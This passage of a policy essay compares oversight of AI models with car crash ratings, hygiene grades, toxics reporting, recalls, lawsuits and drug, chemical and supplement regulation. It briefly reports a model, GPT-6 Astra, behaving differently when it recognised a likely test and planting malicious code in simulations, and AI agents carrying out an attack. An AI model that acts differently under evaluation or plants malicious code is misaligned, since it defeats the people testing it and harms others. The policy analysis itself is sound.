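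The crash-test scores were more useful for identifying bad cars than for ranking good ones. Kahane found no significant difference in risk between cars with exceptional scores and cars with average ones. If tests of AI models work the same way, officials could reasonably use them to warn about the worst safeguards but should be wary of naming the best.

### What the insurers' tests changed

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, runs crash tests but has no legal power over carmakers. In 1995 it began testing cars in a crash that involves 40% of the car's front. Only 16% of vehicles earned a good rating that year, but all did by 2013, according to *Development of Rear-Seat Occupant Safety Metrics for the Moderate Overlap Frontal Evaluation* by Edwards, Jagtap and Jermakian. The paper cites an estimate that drivers of good-rated vehicles are 46% less likely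 to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones.

Estimates of the benefit of a good crash-test rating vary widely. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) puts the odds of a driver's death in a head-on crash 74% lower in a good-rated vehicle than in a poor-rated one, with a plausible range of 28% to 91%. The same study also compared similar vehicles in two-vehicle crashes and found a 34% reduction that could have been due to chance.

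In 2012 the institute added a harder test, in which only 25% of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. By 2016, thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

The institute then crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side, which it had never rated. All seven had good ratings for the driver's side, but only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned one for the passenger's side. The Toyota RAV4 would have rated poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into its cabin than in the driver's-side test, and its door came open. Some makers had evidently strengthened only the side that the institute tested. This was not necessarily cheating, because the institute had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that meant faster improvements.

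This is better evidence of cause than the trend in Kahane's table. The two sides of a RAV4 have the same maker, buyers and legal standards. Those factors cannot explain why one side was much stronger, so the test is the most likely explanation.

Carmakers also began to respond on the passenger's side once the institute started rating it. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported that none of the midsize cars in the first group had a poor or marginal structure, though they were a different class from the SUVs. According to CarBuzz, Kia modified its 2019 Sorento for the test and earned a good rating, while a Ford Explorer and a Jeep Grand Cherokee rated poor.

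Rear seats improved more slowly because American frontal crash tests had not covered rear passengers. By 2008 every new American car had front seat belts that tighten in a crash and then give slightly to protect the chest. Yet 17 of the 32 vehicles that Edwards and her colleagues tested, nearly all from model years 2018 to 2022, had ordinary belts in the back. Europe's main ratings programme began to assess rear-seat protection in 2015, and by 2020 almost all vehicles there had the better belts in the back.

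AI developers are likewise likely to improve whatever the testers measure. If CAISI published only how often a well-known jailbreak works on a model, a developer could block that jailbreak and little else. A model may also behave differently if it identifies a situation as a likely test, as GPT-6 Astra often did. Crash testers don't have this problem, because a car's frame responds to a laboratory barrier as it would to a tree.

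### Restaurant grades and toxic releases

The evidence for two other American disclosure schemes is weaker. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with a hygiene grade, and most of its cities soon required restaurants to display the card in the window. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported three effects of restaurant hygiene grades. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B, although hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before the grades. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, which suggested that kitchens were cleaner and that inspectors had not simply become more generous once a low grade could hurt a business.

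Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reproduced the 20% result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), but found evidence against it. The original study covered hospital admissions from 1995 to 1999. Ho and his colleagues collected admissions from 1983 to 2009 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the cards appeared. The researchers found the same "effect" when they applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading. The effect disappeared when they corrected the statistical model.

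Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, where they still found a pronounced fall in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but no significant fall relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. This is possible, but the outbreak is the simpler explanation because the fall began before grading did.

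The dispute leaves open whether grades affected health. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader noted that better methods could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But without evidence that illness fell, it is harder to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from more lenient inspectors. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after the original study, and somebody cited the illness result in 61% of the debates that Ho and his colleagues identified.

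The Toxics Release Inventory relies even more on trust. A 1986 law requires many industrial plants to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into air, water and soil. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must publish the figures, as explained by GAO, the auditing office of Congress. Reported releases fell by 30% between 2001 and 2010, according to Hiar (2012), who also warned that the industry's estimates sometimes dramatically understated pollution.

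De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. When companies reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones. For lead and nitric acid, the first digits of the reported figures also did not follow the pattern expected of accurate measurements.

Plants that use less than a threshold amount of a chemical need not report it. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that plants dropping below the threshold could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Suppose reported releases fall from 100 tonnes to 50. Up to 20 tonnes of that fall might come from plants that still pollute but no longer report, so the true fall could be as little as 30 tonnes. In preliminary work, Bennear found no significant effect on mercury releases after the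 government lowered the thresholds for mercury and lead, while reported lead releases often rose. She added that disclosure might have had its main effect when the inventory began, but her data could not show whether it did.

Publishing data doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at it, either. ProPublica found figures in the inventory that seemed to show dangerous emissions. Anyone could see them on the EPA's website, yet there had been no public outcry. ProPublica's journalists then discovered that the figures were wrong.

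These cases suggest that publication works best when an outsider measures the product and buyers can easily use the result. Crash testers buy the car and test it themselves, whereas the toxics inventory lists figures that companies calculate about their own plants. CAISI's published evaluations of AI models are closer to crash tests than the transparency reports California requires from AI developers, which are more like the inventory.

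### How recalls perform

A recall depends on someone noticing a defect, and the first signs may be rare and easy to misread. The largest American car recall involved airbags made by the Japanese company Takata. Years of heat and humidity could break down the chemical that inflated them, causing the metal inflator to burst in a crash and spray fragments at the driver or passenger.

One of these airbags ruptured in a Honda in Alabama in 2004. Honda's first recall, in November 2008, covered only about 4,000 cars. Takata did not acknowledge a defect in tens of millions of American vehicles until May 2015. The recalls eventually covered about 67 million airbags in the United States, where the defect has killed at least 28 people and injured more than 400. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data and agreed to pay $1 billion.

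NHTSA had the power to order a recall throughout those years, but it did not know how dangerous the inflators were. Takata, which knew the most about them, was concealing the danger. Approval before sale would probably not have helped, because the airbags worked properly when new and the defect took years to develop. Europe's type approval did not keep Takata's airbags out of European cars.

In an ordinary American recall, roughly a quarter to a third of the vehicles never get repaired. The owner has to learn of the recall, believe it matters and take the car to a dealer. The manufacturer may not know who owns a car that has changed hands several times. Takata's airbag recalls also ran short of replacement parts, and millions of the airbags were still awaiting replacement 15 years after the first recall.

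In 2015, Congress extended recalls to rental fleets, added new ways to notify owners, raised penalties and gave owners more time to obtain a remedy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Members were still considering bills to cover used vehicles in 2017.

### What a recall can undo for an AI model

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it far more completely than a carmaker can recall a car. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a single evening. Such a developer can also replace a faulty filter for everyone at once, without customers having to do anything.

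A model is hard to recall once its weights are published, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it, copy it and remove its safeguards, and the developer usually doesn't know who these people are. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request a recall, but that wouldn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Peloton could offer customers a refund to give up its treadmill, but people who downloaded a model for free have no payment to refund.

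Suppose that a model causes 10 harms a day, such as successful frauds. Officials take 20 days to detect the problem and another 10 to order a withdrawal. If the developer hosts the model, the total is

10 × (20 + 10) = 300 harms,

and then the harm stops. If people have downloaded the model, the same 300 harms occur first. If 40% of its use then continues, so do 4 harms a day, which makes another 300 in 75 days and 1,460 in a year.

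The 40% figure is probably too optimistic as a guide to harm, because criminals are less likely to obey a recall than businesses and law-abiding users. If all the fraudsters kept their copies, the 10 harms a day would continue even if most other people stopped using the model.

Quicker detection would help in both cases. If officials found the problem in 10 days instead of 20, they would prevent 100 harms, as many as if they could order an immediate withdrawal. But AI harms can be hard to trace. Investigators can identify the airbag in a wrecked car, while the victim of a convincing fraud may never learn that a model wrote the message, let alone which one. Even OpenAI did not immediately recognise that its own agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack.

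A veto could have prevented all 300 harms, but only if the test before release had found the flaw. If tests find half of such flaws, a veto prevents 150 harms on average, and every developer must wait for approval, even those with safe models. The government would still need a recall power for the flaws the tests miss. So for frauds by a hosted model, a quick recall may be a reasonable substitute for a veto, because the harm builds up gradually, officials can detect it while most of it is still avoidable, and banks can compensate many of the victims.

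Now suppose that a model helps someone make and release a dangerous pathogen on the tenth day. The first patients may be the first warning, and withdrawing the model on day 30 will not cure them or stop the disease from spreading. Hosting the model makes little difference, because the attacker already has the instructions. A recall limits how long a model stays available, but it cannot take back what the model has already told people or remove malicious code that an agent has planted in other organisations' computers.

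A recall could still prevent a sudden disaster if the warning came from a test rather than from an injury, as CAISI's warning about ChatGPT Agent did. But the tester would have to find the flaw before an attacker does. If an attacker who found it first could kill thousands of people, officials have good reason to want testing finished before release, and to want some power to act on the results. They have even more reason when a model's weights will be published, because publication can't be undone.

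Developers that publish weights could make recall more useful by first offering the model only on their own computers. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, but it planned to publish the weights 11 days after the model went online. In the example above, officials would not have noticed the problem by then.

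## Government findings in lawsuits

A recall can take a dangerous model off the market, but it does not compensate people the model has already hurt. They have to sue for compensation, and a government tester's finding may be their best evidence. A developer that expects such a suit has a reason to act on the finding before release.

In the United States, most of these claims would be for negligence, which is mainly state law. The claimant has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss.

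### A warning four days before release

In a hypothetical case, a government tester tells a developer on day 10 that a simple jailbreak gets the developer's new model to write working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The developer releases the model on day 14 without fixing the problem. On day 60, a criminal uses the jailbreak to lock the records of a hospital group, which loses $30 million and sues.

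The hospital can show the jury a dated document recording the finding, which makes it very hard for the developer to claim that it could not have foreseen the attack. Without that document, the hospital would need experts to persuade the jury that a careful developer would have looked for this jailbreak and found it.

The finding also bears on whether the release was reasonable. American courts often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the finding implied a 20% chance of an attack like this one, and the repair would have cost $2 million. The expected harm would be $6 million, so a reasonable developer would have made the repair. The first section's calculation of what a developer will do has the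 same form, but Hand's test counts the victim's loss even if the developer would not have to pay for it.

Courts can add punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct. Most states require more than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a danger. A manager's email from day 12 saying "we know, ship it anyway" could, together with the finding, be enough. Punitive damages would be much less likely if the manager had ordered another test and honestly but wrongly concluded that the filters would stop the attack.

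If the finding had arrived on day 20, it could not show that the release was careless, but the hospital could still argue that the developer had left a known flaw unfixed for 40 days.

None of this proves the model caused the loss. The hospital has to trace the ransomware to this model, and the developer may reply that the criminal could have used another one. A defendant would want evidence like Anthropic's tests of the Fable 5 bypass, in which weaker models produced the same exploit code. The law is also unsettled on how far a developer owes a duty of care to strangers whom a criminal attacks with its model.

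### The same harm after a clean test

Suppose instead that the tester reported on day 10 that it had found no serious weakness, and the release and the attack happen as before. The developer can tell the jury that government experts with special access missed the flaw, so a careful company might have missed it too. Punitive damages are very unlikely unless the developer's own staff had found the flaw.

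A clean result is not a complete defence, because the hospital will ask what the testers looked for, how long they had and whether the developer gave them the access they wanted. A jury would give little weight to a clean result if the testers had complained of too little time, as the UK AI Security Institute did over GPT-6 Astra. If the hospital claims that the model was a defective product, the developer's knowledge may matter less, though courts disagree about whether software is a product.

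If the clean report cuts the hospital's chance of winning from 60% to 20%, the developer's expected damages fall from $18 million to $6 million. This gives the developer a reason to volunteer for testing, but also to prefer an easy test.

### How claimants could get the finding

Once a suit is under way, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The hospital could ask for the tester's report, the developer's reply and the emails about both. The developer cannot withhold these documents just because they contain trade secrets, though a judge can limit who sees them. Developers sometimes have lawyers commission sensitive internal tests so they can claim lawyer–client privilege over the results. They would find it hard to claim privilege over a government body's report.

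But the hospital has to reach discovery first. A federal court will dismiss a complaint that lacks enough facts to be plausible, and the hospital may not know that the government tested the model. The transparency reports and audit summaries that state laws require may help a little.

Both the California Legislature's act and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* require developers who redact a published report to keep the unredacted text for five years. Most states allow two or three years to bring an ordinary injury claim, so the full text should still exist when a claimant asks for it.

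The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records without suing. It exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a company has given the government. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the exemption has covered commercial information that the company normally keeps private and supplied under an assurance of privacy. The exemption applies more clearly to a developer's own test results than to a government tester's conclusions. A report on unreleased safeguards would contain both, and officials might black out most of it.

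State records laws are no more helpful. California and New York exempt incident reports and assessments of internally used models, and the Illinois General Assembly added its own exemption. These exemptions restrict requests from the public, but they do not obviously stop a judge from ordering a developer to produce its own copies of the documents.

Classified findings are much harder to get. A report based on the NSA's secret benchmark, for example, may well be classified too. If so, the developer could not lawfully give it to the hospital's lawyers, and the government could ask the judge to exclude it under the state-secrets privilege.

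The leading case on that privilege, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), was about an official finding. Three civilians had died in the crash of an Air Force bomber, and their widows asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report because it might reveal secret equipment. The families read it about half a century later and found evidence of poor maintenance and, in their view, no military secrets. Secrecy can also hurt a developer, who could not show a jury a clean test result if the result was classified.

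### Accident reports and other official findings

A claimant who has the finding still needs the court to admit it as evidence. Federal law treats air-crash reports very differently from most other official findings.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air accidents and publishes its view of the cause. Federal law, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), forbids the use of any part of a Board report in a damages suit over the accident it describes. Appeal courts have read this as a flat ban, according to Alan Armstrong Law's *FLIGHTWATCH*. In a case described in Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion*, the judge applied the ban to strike out a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

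The usual justification is that the Board's job is to prevent the next crash. Airlines and manufacturers help its investigators, and they would be less frank if their answers could lose them a lawsuit. The Board can also name a probable cause without worrying about who will have to pay. Claimants still get some help, because courts can admit the investigators' factual reports, which the Board distinguishes from its own conclusions.

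Courts can generally admit findings from most other agencies as evidence. They normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it asserts, but Rule 803(8) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for factual findings from a legally authorised investigation. The law firm McCarter & English explains that Congress favoured admitting these reports because it presumed that public agencies are reliable and have no motive except to inform the public fairly. Garner's *The Public Documents Hearsay Exception for Evaluative Reports* describes a presumption that the reports are admissible unless the other side shows they are untrustworthy.

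The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988) that the exception covers an investigator's conclusions and opinions as well as facts. That case also involved an aircraft crash, but a Navy officer investigated it, so the ban on NTSB reports did not apply.

The exception does not cover everything in an agency's files. In *Romans v. Ford Motor Company* (2021), the car-safety agency had posted documents on its website about its investigation of engine fires. The claimant wanted a federal court in Ohio to treat all of them as public records, but the court accepted only the agency's final report. This suggests that CAISI's conclusions would qualify but a developer's letters in CAISI's files would not. A claimant suing that developer could probably still use the letters, because courts generally admit a party's own statements against it.

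The flat ban covers only the NTSB, so a CAISI report would fall under Rule 803(8). Judges assessing a report's trustworthiness consider the investigators' skill, how promptly they worked and whether they had a motive to favour one side. A lawyer for DeepSeek would mention that the Commerce Secretary used CAISI's report to promote American AI.

Admitting the findings as evidence makes them more powerful, but it may also make testers cautious. An official who expects to defend every word in court may write "we observed some successful attempts" when the developer's engineers needed to hear that the filter does not work. Companies may also share less with testers because the findings could be used against them in court.

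A ban like the one on NTSB reports would protect that frankness, but it would hurt AI claimants more than it hurts air passengers' families. The NTSB reports after a crash, so its report is rarely needed to prove that an airline had been warned, while a finding made before an AI model's release may be the only proof that the developer knew of the danger. Both sides in an air-crash case can also hire engineers to examine the wreckage, but an AI developer may have retired the version of the model that caused the harm.

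As a compromise, courts could admit the date, method and result of the test but exclude the tester's opinion on whether the developer should have released the model. The developer would also have to preserve the version the government tested. Testers could then give blunt advice without depriving claimants of the facts.

### Damages claims after notification and after approval

Giving a government the power to block releases may weaken injured people's legal claims. Federal law can displace state law, an effect called pre-emption. Two Supreme Court cases about Medtronic heart devices show that this can depend heavily on whether officials approved the product.

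The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve the riskiest new devices, and it spent an average of 1,200 hours on each review. Manufacturers could avoid this review by notifying the agency that a device was "substantially equivalent" to one on sale before the law. The FDA spent an average of 20 hours reviewing each of these notices.

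Medtronic used the notification process in 1982 for a pacemaker lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. It failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. She sued under Florida law, alleging that Medtronic had designed the lead badly and had failed to warn about it despite knowing of earlier failures.

In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let Lora Lohr's claims over a failed pacemaker lead proceed. The FDA had only compared the lead with older products and had not required any particular design, so a Florida jury could find that Medtronic had designed it carelessly without contradicting the agency. The FDA had also warned Medtronic that its letter did "not in any way denote official FDA approval".

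In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal approval of a balloon catheter displaced claims under New York law that the catheter was unsafe. The vote was 8 to 1, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA had fully approved the catheter in 1994, and it burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery in 1996. His doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above its limit of eight, and the label warned against using it in arteries like his, but the Court did not decide the case on those facts.

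The majority reasoned that the FDA had weighed the catheter's benefits against its risks and had forbidden Medtronic to make changes affecting safety without permission. A jury that demanded a safer but less effective catheter would upset that balance. The jury would see only the injured patient, not those the device had helped. The ruling still lets patients sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules.

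Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented. She pointed out that the 1976 law created no federal compensation for people injured by approved devices, and doubted that Congress had meant to leave them without a remedy. She quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who had written that even thorough regulation can miss a danger and that lawsuits provide a separate layer of protection.

An access-only mandate for AI resembles notification. If a tester examines a model for three weeks and leaves the release decision to the developer, it has not required the model to take any particular form, so a state damages claim has little to conflict with. Testers could also copy the FDA's letter and state that a clean result is not an approval. Commerce Secretary Lutnick did the opposite when he announced that his department had helped "approve" Fable 5. Anthropic could quote him to a jury, but he was not acting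 under a statute that displaces damages claims over AI.

The parallel is limited because Riegel's defeat depended on both federal approval and a pre-emption clause that Congress had written into the law. The law on drugs has no such clause, as Ginsburg noted. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court upheld an award to a woman who had lost an arm after being given a drug, although the FDA had approved both the drug and its label. Congress could therefore give an AI agency the power to block releases and still let people sue for damages, or it could withhold that power and bar the lawsuits anyway.

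AI models also change more often than catheters. A developer may adjust its filters every week, so a court might find that approval of the June version did not cover the version that caused harm in August.

### Private claims under the state AI laws

None of the three state frontier laws gives an injured person a new right to sue a developer for breaking it. New York and Illinois expressly rule this out. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California reserves the civil penalty for its Attorney General but does not expressly ban private claims. California's law does let employees sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger, and recover their lawyers' fees if they win.

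California and New York also preserve people's rights under other laws. The hospital could therefore bring an ordinary negligence claim and cite the developer's breach of its own safety plan as evidence of carelessness. The developer could blame the criminal, and New York's act expressly protects developers' right to argue that someone or something else was responsible.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to JD Supra's *New California AI Laws Taking Effect in 2026*. If GPT-6 Astra planted malicious code in a real company's software, OpenAI could not avoid liability in California by saying that the model had acted on its own.

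If OpenAI argued that it had not foreseen such an attack, a claimant could cite OpenAI's own system card, which reports that Astra carried one out in the UK institute's simulations. The claimant would therefore not need discovery to show that OpenAI knew of the danger. OpenAI's best answer would be that the test ran without some of the released product's safeguards.

No government test of an AI model has yet served as evidence in a damages case on the public record. How courts would treat one has to be inferred from cases about aircraft, cars and medical devices.

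### Safe harbours for tested models

Some lawmakers have wanted outside assessment to give developers a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some or all liability if it has taken a specified precaution.

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. The law firm Pillsbury called the result a "certification shield", a defence against certain civil claims. According to a summary by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, the developer of a certified model would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. In May 2025, a legislative committee held the bill back. In the final version listed by GovBuddy, an audit counts only as relevant evidence.

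The final version suits AI better. A strong shield would bring in developers that might otherwise avoid assessment, but it would also reward them for finding a lenient assessor and protect them in exactly the cases where the assessor had missed the flaw.

A safe harbour for repairs would be easier to defend. The law could, for example, rule out punitive damages over a flaw that the developer fixed within 30 days of a government warning. Similarly, the federal rules of evidence already bar claimants from using a repair made after an injury as proof that the company was careless. This gives companies less reason to put off repairs.

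### Whether liability makes developers look harder or look away

On one view, testing access influences developers through the threat of lawsuits. The Supreme Court has called damages "a potent method of governing conduct and controlling policy". One developer in the first section's example believed a warning but released its model anyway, because it would bear too little of the harm. A government finding that made victims more likely to win in court could raise the developer's expected loss enough to change that decision.

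The opposing view is that developers will look less closely for flaws if their findings can be used against them. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw with a 20% chance of causing $100 million of harm. If the developer never looks for the flaw, victims have a 30% chance of winning in court, so the developer's expected damages are $6 million. If it finds the flaw and releases the model anyway, the victims' chance rises to 90% and its expected damages rise to $18 million. A repair costs $10 million, so a developer that knows about the flaw will repair it, but it would have saved an expected $4 million by not looking.

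The public would want the repair because the expected harm is $20 million. If the repair cost only $2 million, the developer would also gain by looking for the flaw. Fear of liability therefore does the most damage when repairs are expensive.

Courts can reduce the advantage of not testing by treating a failure to test as careless in itself. If victims had the same 90% chance of winning against a developer that chose not to test, the developer would face $18 million in expected damages whether or not it knew about the flaw, so it would do better to find and fix it. But a jury may struggle to decide which tests a careful developer should have run.

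Developers may avoid testing their models if the findings could be used against them in court. Compulsory testing helps because they can't refuse it. Liability therefore probably works better alongside a mandate than alongside voluntary testing, which a developer's lawyers can decline if they are worried about the results. Under a mandate, developers could still run fewer tests of their own.

### Harm too large to pay for

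Damages give a company too little reason to prevent losses far beyond what it can pay. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and insurance, and its model has a 1% chance of helping someone start an epidemic that costs $500 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $100 million and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the epidemic happened, the victims would recover at most 2% of their losses.

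A government finding might make victims' case much stronger, but it adds little deterrence for a developer that would go bankrupt anyway, because that developer has nothing more to lose. Victims may also be unable to show which model the attacker used.

Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available for damages, and insurers would want to see test results before setting a premium. But insurers also have limits on what they can pay, and few would cover a $500 billion epidemic.

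The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages in smaller cases to deal with this. If a model caused a minor accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would make the developer pay, while it still had the money, for the larger risk it had taken. A government finding from before release could help show how large that risk was. The proposal depends on a smaller accident happening first.

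## Drugs, chemicals and supplements: does notification lead to approval?

Some people want licensing because the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a developer from risking a catastrophe whose damages it could never pay. They disagree about whether mandatory testing without the power to block a release would make licensing more likely. Officials could learn from the testing, and legislators could later give them the power to refuse approval. But legislators could also decide that testing is enough and settle for it instead of licensing.

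The United States has also placed weak pre-market requirements on drugs, industrial chemicals and dietary supplements. Congress replaced them with mandatory official clearance after 24 years for drugs and 40 years for industrial chemicals, but has not done so for supplements after 32 years.

### Drugs, 1906 to 1962

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs, but a company could sell a new drug without testing it or telling the government. In 1937 the firm Massengill sold the drug sulfanilamide dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains that the ingredients were what the company had said they were. Massengill's only offence was calling the product an "elixir", a name the rules reserved for drugs containing ethanol.

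The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to apply to the FDA with evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The application took effect without the agency's approval after a set period, normally 60 days, unless the agency objected.

Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries, came before the FDA under this law. Frances Oldham Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing it, kept asking the company for more evidence, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States. The law worked only because Kelsey was stubborn. A busier or more trusting reviewer could have let thalidomide through by doing nothing.

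The 1962 amendments removed that weakness by keeping each new drug off the market until the FDA approved it. They also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although thalidomide's effectiveness had not been the problem.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, that the agency and its allies in Congress were more responsible for drug laws than disasters were, according to a review in Asterisk. The FDA had wanted the power to approve drugs before the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937. Newspapers gave those deaths limited attention, since most of the victims were African-American men, until an official report highlighted the death of a young white girl.

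In 1962 a reform bill that the FDA had helped draft was failing in Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee then leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post, which published it in July. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the law in October.

Between the two laws, the agency also learned how to review drugs. Before 1938 it had little need for staff who could judge a drug before it was sold. By 1960 it employed doctors to read applications, and it had two decades of files showing what companies' evidence usually lacked. Some companies had started to run randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to a drug or a comparison treatment, so Congress could demand proof of effectiveness that companies knew how to produce.

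Carpenter's account also supports a less flattering reading. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* points out that officials in his model have incentives to gather power as well as to do good work. If so, the growth of the FDA's powers shows that an agency with a good reputation can win the right to approve products, but not that the public needed it to have that right.

### Chemicals, 1976 to 2016

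The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical. If the EPA took no action in that time, the company could go ahead.

Companies had to give the EPA any safety data they already had, but they did not have to run new tests. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reported that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. The tests could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Without test data, the EPA estimated a chemical's toxicity from tests of similar molecules.

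The law also made it hard to demand better evidence. To order tests, the EPA first had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies would make it in large quantities with substantial exposure. If a company had done no testing, officials had little evidence to show a risk. The EPA could restrict a new chemical until the data arrived, but it had to spot the danger within the 90 days.

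Few notices led to restrictions. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* counts 40,151 notices since 1979. Of these, 1,729 ended in consent orders, which set conditions such as workplace protection or later testing, and companies withdrew 2,082 when they faced action. Together, these two groups make up 9.5% of all notices. In a further 1,557 cases, the EPA allowed the chemical but required another notice before any significant new use.

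The withdrawals show that a request for test data can be enough to stop a product. EPA officials told GAO that companies often gave up when the agency asked for such data, because they doubted that the chemical would earn back the cost. This would rarely happen with a frontier model, because a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training will pay for a few more tests.

In 2016 Congress reversed the default. The EPA must now make a finding about the risk of every new chemical before a company may manufacture it. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* gives the results up to April 2025:

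| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Not allowed, at least until the company supplies more data | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |

A federal appeals court cancelled nine of these 23 refusals, so even that count overstates the effect. The main change was in how often the EPA attached conditions. The EPA can restrict a chemical because it lacks information about it, so the restrictions do not prove that 44% of the chemicals were dangerous.

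The new system is slow. GAO (2023) found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days. At a House hearing in January 2026, John Carey of the fragrance and ingredients company dsm-firmenich said that notices had fallen from 593 in 2015 to 154 in 2025, and that innovation had moved abroad. The public health researcher Tracey Woodruff answered that the EPA had approved the "overwhelming" majority of new chemicals, according to Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). The new law may not be the only reason notices fell. In the EPA's figures, the sharpest drop, from 371 to 178, came between the 2018 and 2019 fiscal years, more than two years after the law changed.

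Congress may loosen the requirement. A House draft from January 2026 would limit each review to the uses the company identified, according to Mondaq's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). The draft would also let the EPA decide whether to issue an order when it finds a risk, whereas current law requires one. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reported that in August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate not to weaken the law.

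### Supplements since 1994

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 covers products such as vitamins, herbs and sports nutrition. It accepts any ingredient that American supplements contained before 15 October 1994. A company that wants to use a newer ingredient must send the FDA evidence that it is safe 75 days before selling the product, unless the ingredient is already in the food supply in the same chemical form. The company can then start selling without approval, though the FDA warns that a lack of response does not mean it has found the ingredient safe.

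No authoritative list of the old ingredients exists, so each company decides for itself whether its ingredient is new. Most seem to decide that it is not. The number of supplements on the market grew from 4,000 in 1994 to about 55,000 in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* (2014), and may now be as high as 100,000. Yet SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Number of unfiled NDIs is hard to pin down in supplement sector* reported that the FDA's database listed only 1,316 notifications since 1995.

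These numbers do not give a compliance rate, because many new products contain only old ingredients. The FDA does not know how many notifications it should have received. But Steven Tave, whose FDA office regulated supplements, calculated that companies had submitted only a small fraction of the required notifications, according to Natural Products Insider's *FDA official highlights noncompliance with dietary ingredient requirement, enforcement challenges*.

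The law gives companies a reason not to notify the FDA. Over about 25 years, the FDA accepted an average of only 39% of notifications without objection, although the rate rose to 61% in fiscal year 2023, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Most NDI notifications to FDA receive good day letter in FY23*. Suppose a new ingredient would earn a company $1 million, and notifying the FDA carries a 50% chance of an objection that ends the project. Notifying then costs the company $500,000 on average. If the company doesn't notify the FDA and has a 2% chance of being caught and losing $2 million in profit and penalties, its average cost is $40,000.

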